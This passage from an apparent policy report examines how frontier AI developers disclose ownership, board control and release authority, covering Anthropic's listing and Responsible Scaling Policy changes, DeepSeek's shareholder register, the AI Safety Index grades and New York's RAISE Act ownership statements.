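The shorter deadlines apply to large companies that have been reporting for at least a year, so Anthropic's first annual report should be due by March 31, 2027.

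The current report comes closest to a dated update with a reason. If a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the circumstances and file any letter the director has written about it. If such a rule had applied to OpenAI in 2023, a director who quit over safety could have put the reason on the public record. When Kreps left Anthropic's board in May 2026, the company was still private and had no such duty, so loops could only guess that a conflict of interest was the cause.

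The rule covers directors but not trustees. If a trustee resigned because Anthropic was ignoring safety advice, the company would not have to report it within four days, even though the trustees choose most of the board. It also would not have to report that a seat had stayed empty, or that its safety framework had changed, unless the framework change fell into another reportable category. The company can announce such changes voluntarily, and it would have to discuss them in a later report if they became important enough to investors.

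### Do rules for investors help the public?

One could object that securities law was designed to help people decide whether to buy a share at a given price, not to promote safety. A risk that falls mainly on others may be material to investors only if it leads to lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers.

Anthropic's prospectus gives this objection some support. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, which is more than SpaceX described. In October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, who both hold seats that the trust fills. But Stokel-Walker found it unclear who makes the final decision. OpenAI has a clause that lets a safety committee halt a release, but it exists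 because two attorneys general were protecting a charity's purpose, not because OpenAI was selling shares.

Writing for investors may also affect how a company describes danger. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the risk of catastrophe and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Anthropic did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but a company that wants people to buy its stock has a reason not to dwell on when it would give up profit.

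On ownership and control, though, investors and the public need much of the same information. Both want to know who can replace the directors, and securities law made Anthropic explain this in far more detail than it had in response to three years of questions from bloggers. The trust agreement became public because of the listing. The law also gives the company a reason to be accurate, because investors can sue Anthropic, its directors and the executives who signed the filing if it contained a materially false statement. A mistake in the 2023 post would have been much less risky.

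Listing also made it easier for stockholders to sue over Anthropic's public purpose. Before it, they needed to own about $19 billion of stock, based on the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. After it, they needed only $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price, which a pension fund or a wealthy safety campaigner could afford. They would still face Delaware's lenient standard for directors, but they could build their case from public filings.

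## What Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Chinese developers disclose

Anthropic's listing filings are almost entirely about an AI lab. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are parts of much larger listed companies, whose filings have to cover the whole business. Those filings show who can replace the board, but the companies don't have to disclose who inside them can stop the release of a dangerous model unless that would matter to investors in the whole group.

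### Who can stop a release at Google DeepMind and Meta

The labs' safety frameworks are a better place to look. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares them as of June 3, 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

| Lab | Who approves a release | Who else could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" | The board and the trust, if the case for going ahead rests largely on rivals posing a greater risk; otherwise unclear |
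| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The board's safety committee |
| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | Not stated |
| Meta | Chief AI officer | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated |

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave examples of the bodies that review its plans, including an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council. The Future of Life Institute could not identify any particular decision-making body in version 3.1, from April 2026, and concluded that it was unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the company's executives. Google DeepMind could move the decision from a safety council to a product executive without changing the framework's wording, so outsiders would see no change.

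Meta's framework, also from April 2026, is clearer. It makes the chief AI officer responsible for approving releases, so the public at least knows whom to hold to account. But the same executive supervises the director who carries out the risk assessments, and the framework doesn't describe any way for the director to block a release if the two disagree about whether a model is safe enough. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the framework doesn't specify what power the board has over a particular model.

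### Google's unnamed ethics board

Google DeepMind has historically said little about its internal oversight. Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board as part of its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. The public learned of the board only through a leak to The Information. Three years later, The Guardian reported that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met. The newspaper had asked both companies several times and received one answer on the record.

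Senior people at DeepMind still cited the board as one way the company was trying to lead on ethics. They were asking for credit, but nobody outside could check whether the board had done good work or had ever met. If Google had dissolved it, outsiders would have had no membership list or record of meetings to show the change.

Google's experience with a more public body helps explain why a company might prefer secrecy. In 2019, Google set up an outside council to advise it on AI and closed it little more than a week later. Afifi-Sabet's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* quotes Google's explanation that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* notes that critics had objected to some of the council's members. It also relays a report that Google was closing a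 British panel that had reviewed DeepMind's health work since 2016.

Naming the council's members hurt Google, but it let people object before the council had advised on anything. Google's announcement also gave the public a date and a reason for the council's closure, neither of which was available for the 2014 board.

### Mistral

Mistral, the leading European developer, is a private French company that announces its main investors when it raises money. In September 2025, for example, it announced that ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making equipment, had led its latest funding round. The public can learn from such an announcement where the money came from, but not who elects the directors or who could delay a model.

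Mistral has published little that would answer those questions. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, in which AI companies agreed to develop internal governance frameworks, assign responsibility for safety and be suitably transparent about both. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from Mistral and urged it to publish one along with its governance structure. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy, but the institute could not find a public copy.

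### Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba

How much outsiders can learn about a Chinese AI developer depends partly on which company in its group they look at. Many of these developers have had a holding company abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, and an operating company in China. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) explains that the Chinese company's shareholders are on a public register, while the foreign company's usually become public only if it lists on a stock exchange. WireScreen sells ownership data, so it benefits if readers think owners are hard to trace, but it explains how it calculated its figures.

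Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on January 8 and 9, 2026, and had to publish prospectuses. Z.ai's prospectus shows that eight shareholders who act together hold 30.2% of the company. Government bodies hold another 4.9%, and Tsinghua University, where Z.ai began, holds 3.5%.

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, held 72.1% of the votes when the company listed, through shares with extra voting rights. By August, after MiniMax had sold more stock, Yan's companies held 22.7% of the shares. The different dates prevent an exact comparison, but the figures show how little of the economic risk a controlling founder may bear. Readers can work out from the MiniMax and Z.ai prospectuses who controls each company. Z.ai still had no public safety framework after its listing, according to the Future of Life Institute, which did not assess MiniMax.

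Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder of MiniMax, with 12.6% in WireScreen's August records, and also competes with it, since Alibaba's cloud division makes the Qwen models. Alibaba has also invested in Moonshot, another rival. Press estimates of that stake range from the mid-teens to 36%, and WireScreen found that neither company had confirmed a figure. The size of the stake is therefore unclear even though Alibaba is a listed company.

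Alibaba tells staff in its code of ethics to report violations to a compliance officer. The copy the Future of Life Institute used is from a 2014 SEC filing, long before Qwen existed, and Alibaba may have updated the code since. The institute found no public whistleblower policy or safety framework from Alibaba's cloud division.

### DeepSeek's owners in the company register

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is known for capable models that anyone can download. In November 2026 it was still private and had released no details of its second round of outside funding, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The public found out about the investors because DeepSeek had to update the company register.

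The update took effect on November 17. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) listed the five shareholders, whose stakes add up to 100%.

| Registered shareholder | Stake | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% | Mostly DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Himself |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership | 17.27% | Investors in the second round |
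| Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership | 7.04% | Investors in the first round |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | The Chinese state |

Chengyan alone has 31 outside investors, including Tencent, the battery maker CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom. They don't vote on DeepSeek's affairs. The managing partner of both Chengyan and Chengli is a company 99% owned by Liang (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*). This company's share of Chengyan's capital fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the investors joined (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*), but it still controls how Chengyan votes its 17.27% of DeepSeek.

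The state fund is the exception because it invested in DeepSeek directly and kept its voting rights in the first round, as The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* reported in June. With 0.39%, it can't outvote Liang, but a state investor may have influence beyond its votes.

In 2026, the press and data companies gave at least five figures for Liang's stake, and all five could be correct:

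- In April, he raised his directly registered stake from 1% to 34%, and his effective ownership was 84.3%, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital*.
- In August, after the first outside investment, WireScreen calculated his effective ownership as 81.6%.
- In November, his directly registered stake was 25.6%, and IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reported an estimate of 67.4% for his effective ownership.

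The 84.3% from April and the 25.6% from November measure different things, and Liang had sold no votes to the new investors. A reader who compared the two figures might still think that he had lost control.

### What the register leaves out

The register lists who bought a stake and when, but not what they paid. Chengyan's registered capital is about 3.4 billion yuan, while press reports put the second round at 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion). The register can still be used for a rough check of those reports. Tencent supplied 9.57% of Chengyan's capital, so it holds about 1.65% of DeepSeek through that partnership. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, this stake is worth about 10.2 billion yuan, close to the 10 billion that Tencent reportedly paid.

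The register also didn't show the terms of the investments. The public learned only from The Information that first-round investors have no votes and can't sell for five years, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gave details of the second-round investors on October 30, 18 days before the register changed.

Many of the registered investors are funds that have their own owners. In *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, 杨 (2026) traced one of them to 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili and the drinks chain Mixue. State money can be just as hard to see. None of Moonshot's 13 direct shareholders is a government body, but WireScreen traced their owners and found 18 government bodies with a combined 18.1%. 刘 relays reports that state capital supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second round, which would be about 4.7% of the company,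 twelve times the stake that the register shows for the national fund.

杨 reports that DeepSeek's investors received limited information about the company and that most requests for better terms failed. Investors who want a share of a popular company may accept knowing little about it, so private fundraising won't necessarily make a lab more open.

DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare a Shanghai listing, and 刘 cites market reports that the company planned to file a prospectus by the end of 2026. A CITIC subsidiary supplied 7.65% of Chengyan's capital, which makes its indirect stake in DeepSeek worth about $1.2 billion. CITIC would therefore be advising on a share sale while standing to gain from a high price. This may be legal and even common, but buyers should be able to read about it in the prospectus.

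The register has gaps, but it contains more than the US requires a private company to disclose. In December 2026, the public could identify all of DeepSeek's registered shareholders and the 31 investors in its second round. OpenAI has published no comparable list. Chinese reporters also noticed DeepSeek's change within two days, far sooner than anyone reported xAI's change of legal form. Data services that make Chinese company records easy to search probably helped.

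The register doesn't show who would stop the release of a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework, governance structure or whistleblower policy at DeepSeek. Liang has the votes to stop a release, but DeepSeek has published nothing that identifies anyone who could stop a release he wanted.

### The AI Safety Index's governance grades

The AI Safety Index is the broadest recent comparison of these companies. The July 2026 edition covers nine developers and evidence up to June 3. The institute's staff collected the evidence from public sources and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. They could weigh the evidence as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

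The "Governance and Accountability" area has four indicators. One covers the company's structure and mandate, and the other three cover whistleblowing: how much of the policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated staff who raised concerns.

| Company | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy score (out of 10) | What the evidence sheet on company structure describes |
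|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | Public benefit corporation and trust |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | Foundation, company and the 2025 restructuring |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 5.6 | "For-profit company (part of Google)" |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | "For-profit company" |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.5 | "For-profit company" |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | Loss of benefit corporation status and sale to SpaceX |
| Z.ai | F | 0.0 | "For-profit company" |
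| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 | "For-profit company" |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 | "For-profit company" |

The grade is a weak measure of how well a company discloses its owners and conflicts of interest. The structure indicator measures whether a company's legal form puts safety ahead of profit, so a conventional company that published every shareholder, vote and conflict could still score poorly on it.

The experts also received little evidence on company structure. Z.ai's prospectus had been public for almost five months by the cut-off date, but the experts received only three words about Z.ai's structure. The sheet on Anthropic was unchanged from the summer of 2025. It described the trust's board majority as still to come, although directors chosen by the trust had briefly held a majority that spring. None of the nine sheets names an outside investor or discusses a director's conflict of interest.

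Whistleblowing has some bearing on conflicts of interest, because an employee may be the first to learn that an executive has an undisclosed stake in a supplier. The most relevant item in the policy scores is whether staff can report senior executives through a separate channel. OpenAI and Google received full marks for this, and Anthropic and Meta received none. Anthropic sends complaints about its responsible scaling officer to a board member, among others, but that arrangement is narrower. Anthropic still had the highest grade in the area.

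The low grades for Chinese companies are even harder to interpret. The institute notes that China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, particularly in AI safety, so three of the four indicators partly reflect national law. It also acknowledges that because it relies on public evidence, it can't easily tell a secretive company from a badly run one. The experts disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some saw nothing to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies.

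The survey may have been more useful to the public than the grades. Google had no public whistleblower policy for Google DeepMind, but it described its internal one when outsiders asked in this regular survey, and the institute published its answers. The companies that most needed to explain themselves were less cooperative. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and xAI failed to take part for the first time since the first edition.

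A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published ratings that included a more direct measure, how well a company reports its governance structure to outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 75%, Google DeepMind and Meta 25%, and xAI 10%. These scores fit the differences between the companies' safety frameworks, though the ratings left out Mistral and the Chinese developers. The measure made up only about 0.4% of a company's total score, so publishing its whole governance structure would barely have improved a company's rating. The scores are from July 2025, before OpenAI's restructuring and the listings of SpaceX and Anthropic.

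## New York's ownership statement for AI developers

From January 1, 2027, the largest AI developers must tell New York State who owns them. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, requires more of private companies than of listed ones, so OpenAI may have to name shareholders it has never publicly identified, while Anthropic may not have to name any. It is uncertain whether the public will see the names.

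Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Act in March 2026, after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law on advanced AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Which developers must file

The duty applies to a "large frontier developer", which the New York State Senate's copy of the bill defines with two tests. The company must have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, so SpaceX's revenue counts towards xAI's total.

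The Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it can apply to a developer based in California or China that has no office in the state.

The revenue test excludes a lab that has raised billions of dollars but sells little. Such a lab may depend on a few backers even more than OpenAI does, but it would not have to name them until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

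### What the statement must contain

The official text, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires four things:

- the developer's name and every name it does business under
- its main address and any offices in New York
- its large owners
- three people whom officials can contact.

If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer on the filing date, and anyone who held 5% or more at some point in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 50%, and the statement doesn't have to name former owners.

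The five-year look-back also covers investors whose stakes fell below the reporting threshold without a sale. If an early backer with 6% buys no new shares and drops to 4% as the company raises money, it moves from the list of current owners to the list of former ones. A statement filed on January 1, 2027, would go back to the start of 2022, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The section requires a list of owners but not the size of their stakes. An investor's stake could grow from 6% to 45% without changing the list. The state office that receives the statements can require more information, so it could ask for percentages without a new law.

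Even with a 5% threshold, the list of owners may be short. If DeepSeek met the Act's two tests, it would have to name its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and probably the partnerships that hold its shares. It would not have to name Tencent, which appears in the Chinese company register but has an indirect stake of only about 1.65%.

### Whom five developers would name

The Act doesn't define "interest" or "beneficially own", and the results for listed companies depend on whether votes count.

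| Developer | Threshold | If only a share of the equity counts | If votes also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, probably SoftBank and perhaps Greg Brockman | The same |
| Anthropic | 50% | Nobody | The co-founders' holding company |
| xAI | 50% | SpaceX | SpaceX and Elon Musk |
| Google | 50% | Alphabet, its listed parent | Alphabet, and perhaps Google's two founders |
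| Meta | 50% | Nobody | Mark Zuckerberg |

Microsoft and the Foundation each held more than a quarter of OpenAI in October 2025, so both should still be far above 5%. SoftBank's $41 billion investment was about 8% of the company's $500 billion valuation at that time. Brockman, OpenAI's president, is closer to 5%, with a stake estimated at nearly $30 billion. That is about 5% of the company if OpenAI was worth $600 billion on the date of the estimate, and a larger share if it was worth less. If he has since dropped below 5%, he belongs on the list of former owners. Sam Altman would appear on neither list, because he holds no direct equity.

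Anthropic listed its shares six weeks before the law takes effect. Had it stayed private, it would have had to name Amazon and Google, which hold 14.6% and 13.4%. It would also have had to list any founder who had held 5% or more in the previous five years, even though each founder now owns only about 1.8%. The threshold for public companies is 50%, so Anthropic can leave out Amazon and Google, and it doesn't have to list former owners.

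xAI's position is complicated because it is a private company with a listed parent. Read literally, both thresholds apply to it. The 5% rule covers cases where the developer *or* its ultimate parent is private, and the 50% rule covers cases where either is listed. Legislators probably meant the 50% rule for subsidiaries of listed companies, since otherwise it would rarely apply to them alone. But if the 5% rule applied too, xAI would have to name everyone who had held 5% of it before SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and Musk would appear as a current owner through his 42% of SpaceX. Google raises the same question as a subsidiary of Alphabet.

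Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes together, though neither has held half alone. The Act's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could treat the two as one owner if they coordinate their votes. The definition could also stop an investor from avoiding the 5% threshold by splitting a stake among cooperating funds.

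### Is a vote an "interest"?

Anthropic's Class F share, which belongs to the co-founders' company, carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Whether it is a 50% "interest" in Anthropic depends on what the state measures:

- By share of profits, nobody reaches 50%, and Anthropic's list of owners is blank.
- By share of the general vote, Anthropic must name the founders' company.
- By power to choose directors, it must name the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven.

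The federal securities definition of a beneficial owner supports counting votes, because it covers anyone with the power to vote a share, regardless of who gets the profit. Under that definition, the founders' company clearly owns the Class F share. But the definition doesn't determine what fraction of the company that share represents, and the New York threshold depends on that fraction.

Another New York law gives some help. Lewis Brisbois' *New York Governor Signs LLC Transparency Act Legislation* (2024) explains that the state's law on limited liability companies (LLCs) has two tests for a beneficial owner: "substantial control" of the company, and owning or controlling at least 25% of the ownership interests. A lawyer for Anthropic could argue that New York legislators mention control separately when they want to include it, and didn't in section 1428. A lawyer for the state could reply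 that the LLC law shows that New York's idea of beneficial ownership includes control.

The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of owning an interest in a company a little better, but it serves the section's purpose badly. Under it, Anthropic and Meta could file statements that list no owners, even though a few people hold most of the general vote at each company. Anthropic could avoid the dispute with almost no extra work by naming both the founders' company and the trust, since its prospectus already describes both.

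### When a company must file again

A developer must renew its statement every two years, when ownership of the model changes hands, or when the reported information changes materially, whichever comes first. The event triggers matter more than the two-year limit, because an AI company's ownership can change several times in two years. Applying them to past events shows what they would cover:

| Event | Would it require a new statement? |
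|---|---|
| xAI gives up its benefit corporation status, May 2024 | Probably not, since the statement doesn't cover legal form |
| OpenAI restructures, October 2025 | Yes, if it changed who held 5% |
| SpaceX buys xAI, February 2026 | Yes, because xAI has a new owner |
| A director chosen by Anthropic's trust resigns, May 2026 | No |
| Anthropic lists its shares, November 2026 | Probably, and the new list could be shorter |

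The transfer trigger applies to the transfer of a model, not the sale of the company that made it. When SpaceX bought xAI, xAI's models may well have stayed with xAI, so a sale like that would be covered only if it counted as a material change. The Act doesn't define "material" in this context.

Section 1428 also sets no deadline for filing after a change. A listed company usually has four business days to report a change of control to the SEC. In New York, a developer that took three months to report a new 20% shareholder could argue that it had renewed its statement as the law required.

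### Penalties

After giving notice and a hearing, the state can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or correct false information, which comes to $365,000 for a full year. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1,000 about every half second. The fine won't deter a company with a serious reason to hide an investor.

New York's attorney general may be able to seek larger penalties. The Act allows civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document. Section 1428 uses the word "filed", so a developer could dispute whether these penalties apply, but the section also says its daily fine is added to any other penalty. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a team to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes'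 *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Private citizens can't sue under the Act.

Section 1428 also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This ban would threaten a developer far more than the fine, but the section describes no procedure for shutting a model down.

### What the public will see

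The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed ownership statements, but Section 1428 doesn't require it to publish the statements themselves. A reader may therefore learn that OpenAI filed a statement without learning whom it named.

The duty can arguably be read more broadly. The section adds that "such publication shall not include the contact information" for the three people officials can call. A list of companies would not include those details anyway, so the exception makes more sense if legislators expected the state to publish the rest of each statement. The legislature also wrote in the bill's findings that developers' disclosures should inform both the government and the public. Still, the section requires only a list of developers, so an office that published nothing more would comply.

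Anyone could also request an ownership statement under New York's Freedom of Information Law. The RAISE Act exempts reports of safety incidents and assessments of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models from that law, but it does not exempt ownership statements. The state could still refuse a request on general grounds such as personal privacy.

Legislators faced this problem before with the LLC law. An earlier version of that bill, also published by the New York State Senate, provided that releasing a beneficial owner's name and business address would not count as an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Chambers' *To Disclose or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question* explains that a later amendment made the owners' details confidential, with access only for certain purposes such as law enforcement. The RAISE Act has neither provision, so someone will probably have to request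 a statement to find out whether the state treats it as public or confidential.

### How the state is putting the law into practice

The Act gives these duties to a new office in the New York Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) made its first full-time hire only in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the department has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade, so DIGIT has experienced colleagues.

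On November 10, DIGIT opened an online portal for developers to register. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), which draws on the statute and the state's announcements, reports that the state had not said which companies had registered and that the portal is behind a login. Outsiders therefore can't check the wording of the form's question about owners. Bot Mutiny doesn't mention any rule that defines an "interest" or sets a deadline for reporting changes.

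DIGIT has the power to write such rules. It can also consider new reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. This power could matter more than the wording of section 1428, because DIGIT could use it to ask for each owner's votes and economic stake and publish the answers.

### Arguments for and against the rule

The best argument for section 1428 is that it covers private companies, which face few requirements under US securities law until they list. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027 and could delay it again, but it can't legally delay this statement. The 5% rule also counts any kind of "interest", so a private company's statement would have to include a large investor with no votes, such as Amazon at Anthropic. The list of former owners would help an investigator find out who had a stake when the company made a particular decision,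 but only roughly, because the section doesn't require dates of ownership.

Developers could object to the work and expense of filing. Filling in the form should take little work for a company that knows its own shareholders, although tracing the people behind an investment fund can take more. At most 20 separate owners can each hold 5% of the equity, which limits the effort. The fee may be a larger burden. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that developers must pay a proportional share of what it costs the state to run the system. Few companies are likely to meet both of the Act's tests, so each could pay a noticeable part of DIGIT's budget, but all of them have revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates.

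Some investors have a stronger claim to privacy than others. At a valuation of $500 billion, a 5% stake in OpenAI is worth $25 billion, and the public has a strong interest in knowing who holds that much of a company with such powerful technology. The case for disclosure is weaker for a person who sold a stake in a much smaller developer four years ago and no longer has any influence over it. The state could publish the names of current owners and let only officials see those of former owners, unless a former owner still has a contract with the developer or a seat on its board.

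The 50% threshold spares listed companies from repeating most of what they have already told the SEC about their large shareholders, since most will have at most one name to report. But it relies on securities filings to cover everyone below 50%, and the SEC's 5% rules may not cover Amazon's and Google's non-voting stakes in Anthropic. A single 5% threshold for all developers would have covered both stakes, and a listed company could meet it by sending New York a copy of what it had already published.

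### What the statement leaves out

Section 1428 requires a developer to disclose its owners. The developer need not name its directors, explain who can remove them or identify who can stop a model's release. OpenAI would have to list the Foundation as an owner of about a quarter of the company, alongside Microsoft, but would not have to disclose that the Foundation alone appoints the board. A reader who relied only on the statement could easily conclude that the two had similar power.

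The statement also leaves out conflicts of interest. OpenAI would not have to report Altman's stake in Helion, the fusion company that has agreed to sell it power, because the stake is in a supplier and not in OpenAI itself. xAI would not have to report its $20.2 billion in leases from a firm run by a SpaceX director. The statement also omits the terms of investments, such as the condition that let OpenAI's investors turn their money into debt.

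A developer also does not have to explain a change in its owners. The Act requires developers to publish a justification when they materially change their safety frameworks, so legislators had a model for such a rule but did not use it here. If a 10% shareholder disappeared from the list of current owners, New York officials would learn that the stake had fallen below 5%, but not whether the investor had needed cash, objected to the company's approach to safety, or sold to a buyer who wanted to change that approach.

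## Changes to safety commitments and the laws that require dates and reasons

New York will require a developer to publish a reason when it changes its safety framework, and California and the European Union have similar rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a good test of what such rules can achieve, because Anthropic had been publishing dated versions, usually with reasons, for nearly two years before the first of these rules took effect. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's best-known promise, to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models.

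### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, ends with a changelog that covers every version since the first.

| Version | Effective date | Main change | Reason in the changelog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version | Not applicable |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | More flexible safeguards; full tests every six months instead of three | Frequent tests left too little time to improve the methods |
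| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New danger thresholds; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds don't fall neatly into levels |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | No required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so the effect on risk is small |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the pause commitment | Link to a separate post |
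| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research | To reflect Anthropic's intent better |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To track the threat better |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely |

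Version 3.4 was still current on December 2, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) last updated the policy's web page.

The most useful entries include facts that reflect badly on the company. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests in 2024, it also admitted on its page of policy updates (2026) that it had finished its latest tests three days late under the old rule. Readers can weigh the official reason for the change, better tests, against the possibility that Anthropic relaxed the rule because it had just missed a deadline.

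A changelog can also record a change where few people will notice it. Anthropic's policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at higher levels. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It launched its first model with ASL-3 protections, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, and the journalist Garrison Lovely noticed that the promise was no longer in the policy. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), he reported that the main version history didn't flag the removal, although a linked copy with the edits marked discussed it.

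Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one defined the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered tests to detect the warning signs. The changelog inside the policy mentions both the commitment that Anthropic added in March 2025 and the one it dropped, but the website's summary of version 2.1 still mentions only the addition.

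### What the pause commitment required

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described this promise as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), spelled out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready:

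- Anthropic would use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers.
- If it could not do that, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).
- It would pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

An exception in a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. The exception in the 2023 version was narrower and applied only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published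 by the research organisation GovAI.

The board could also amend the policy at any time. The pause commitment was therefore conditional and revocable from the start, but someone who read only Anthropic's description of its "most notable aspect" would not have known that.

### What replaced it

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to the whole industry. It will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Once its models reached a higher level of capability, the old policy would have required security strong enough to stop most states from stealing them. Anthropic now only recommends that level of security.

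Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

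Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked "likely enough that we want to prepare for it."

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined yearly gain is 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

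Anthropic clarified this definition twice in 2026. In April, it explained that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In July, it added that a large speedup from AI would not count if other factors slowed research down by as much. These clarifications may be sensible, but they also affect when Anthropic has to consider a delay, so readers can't judge how much a change matters by whether the company calls it a clarification.

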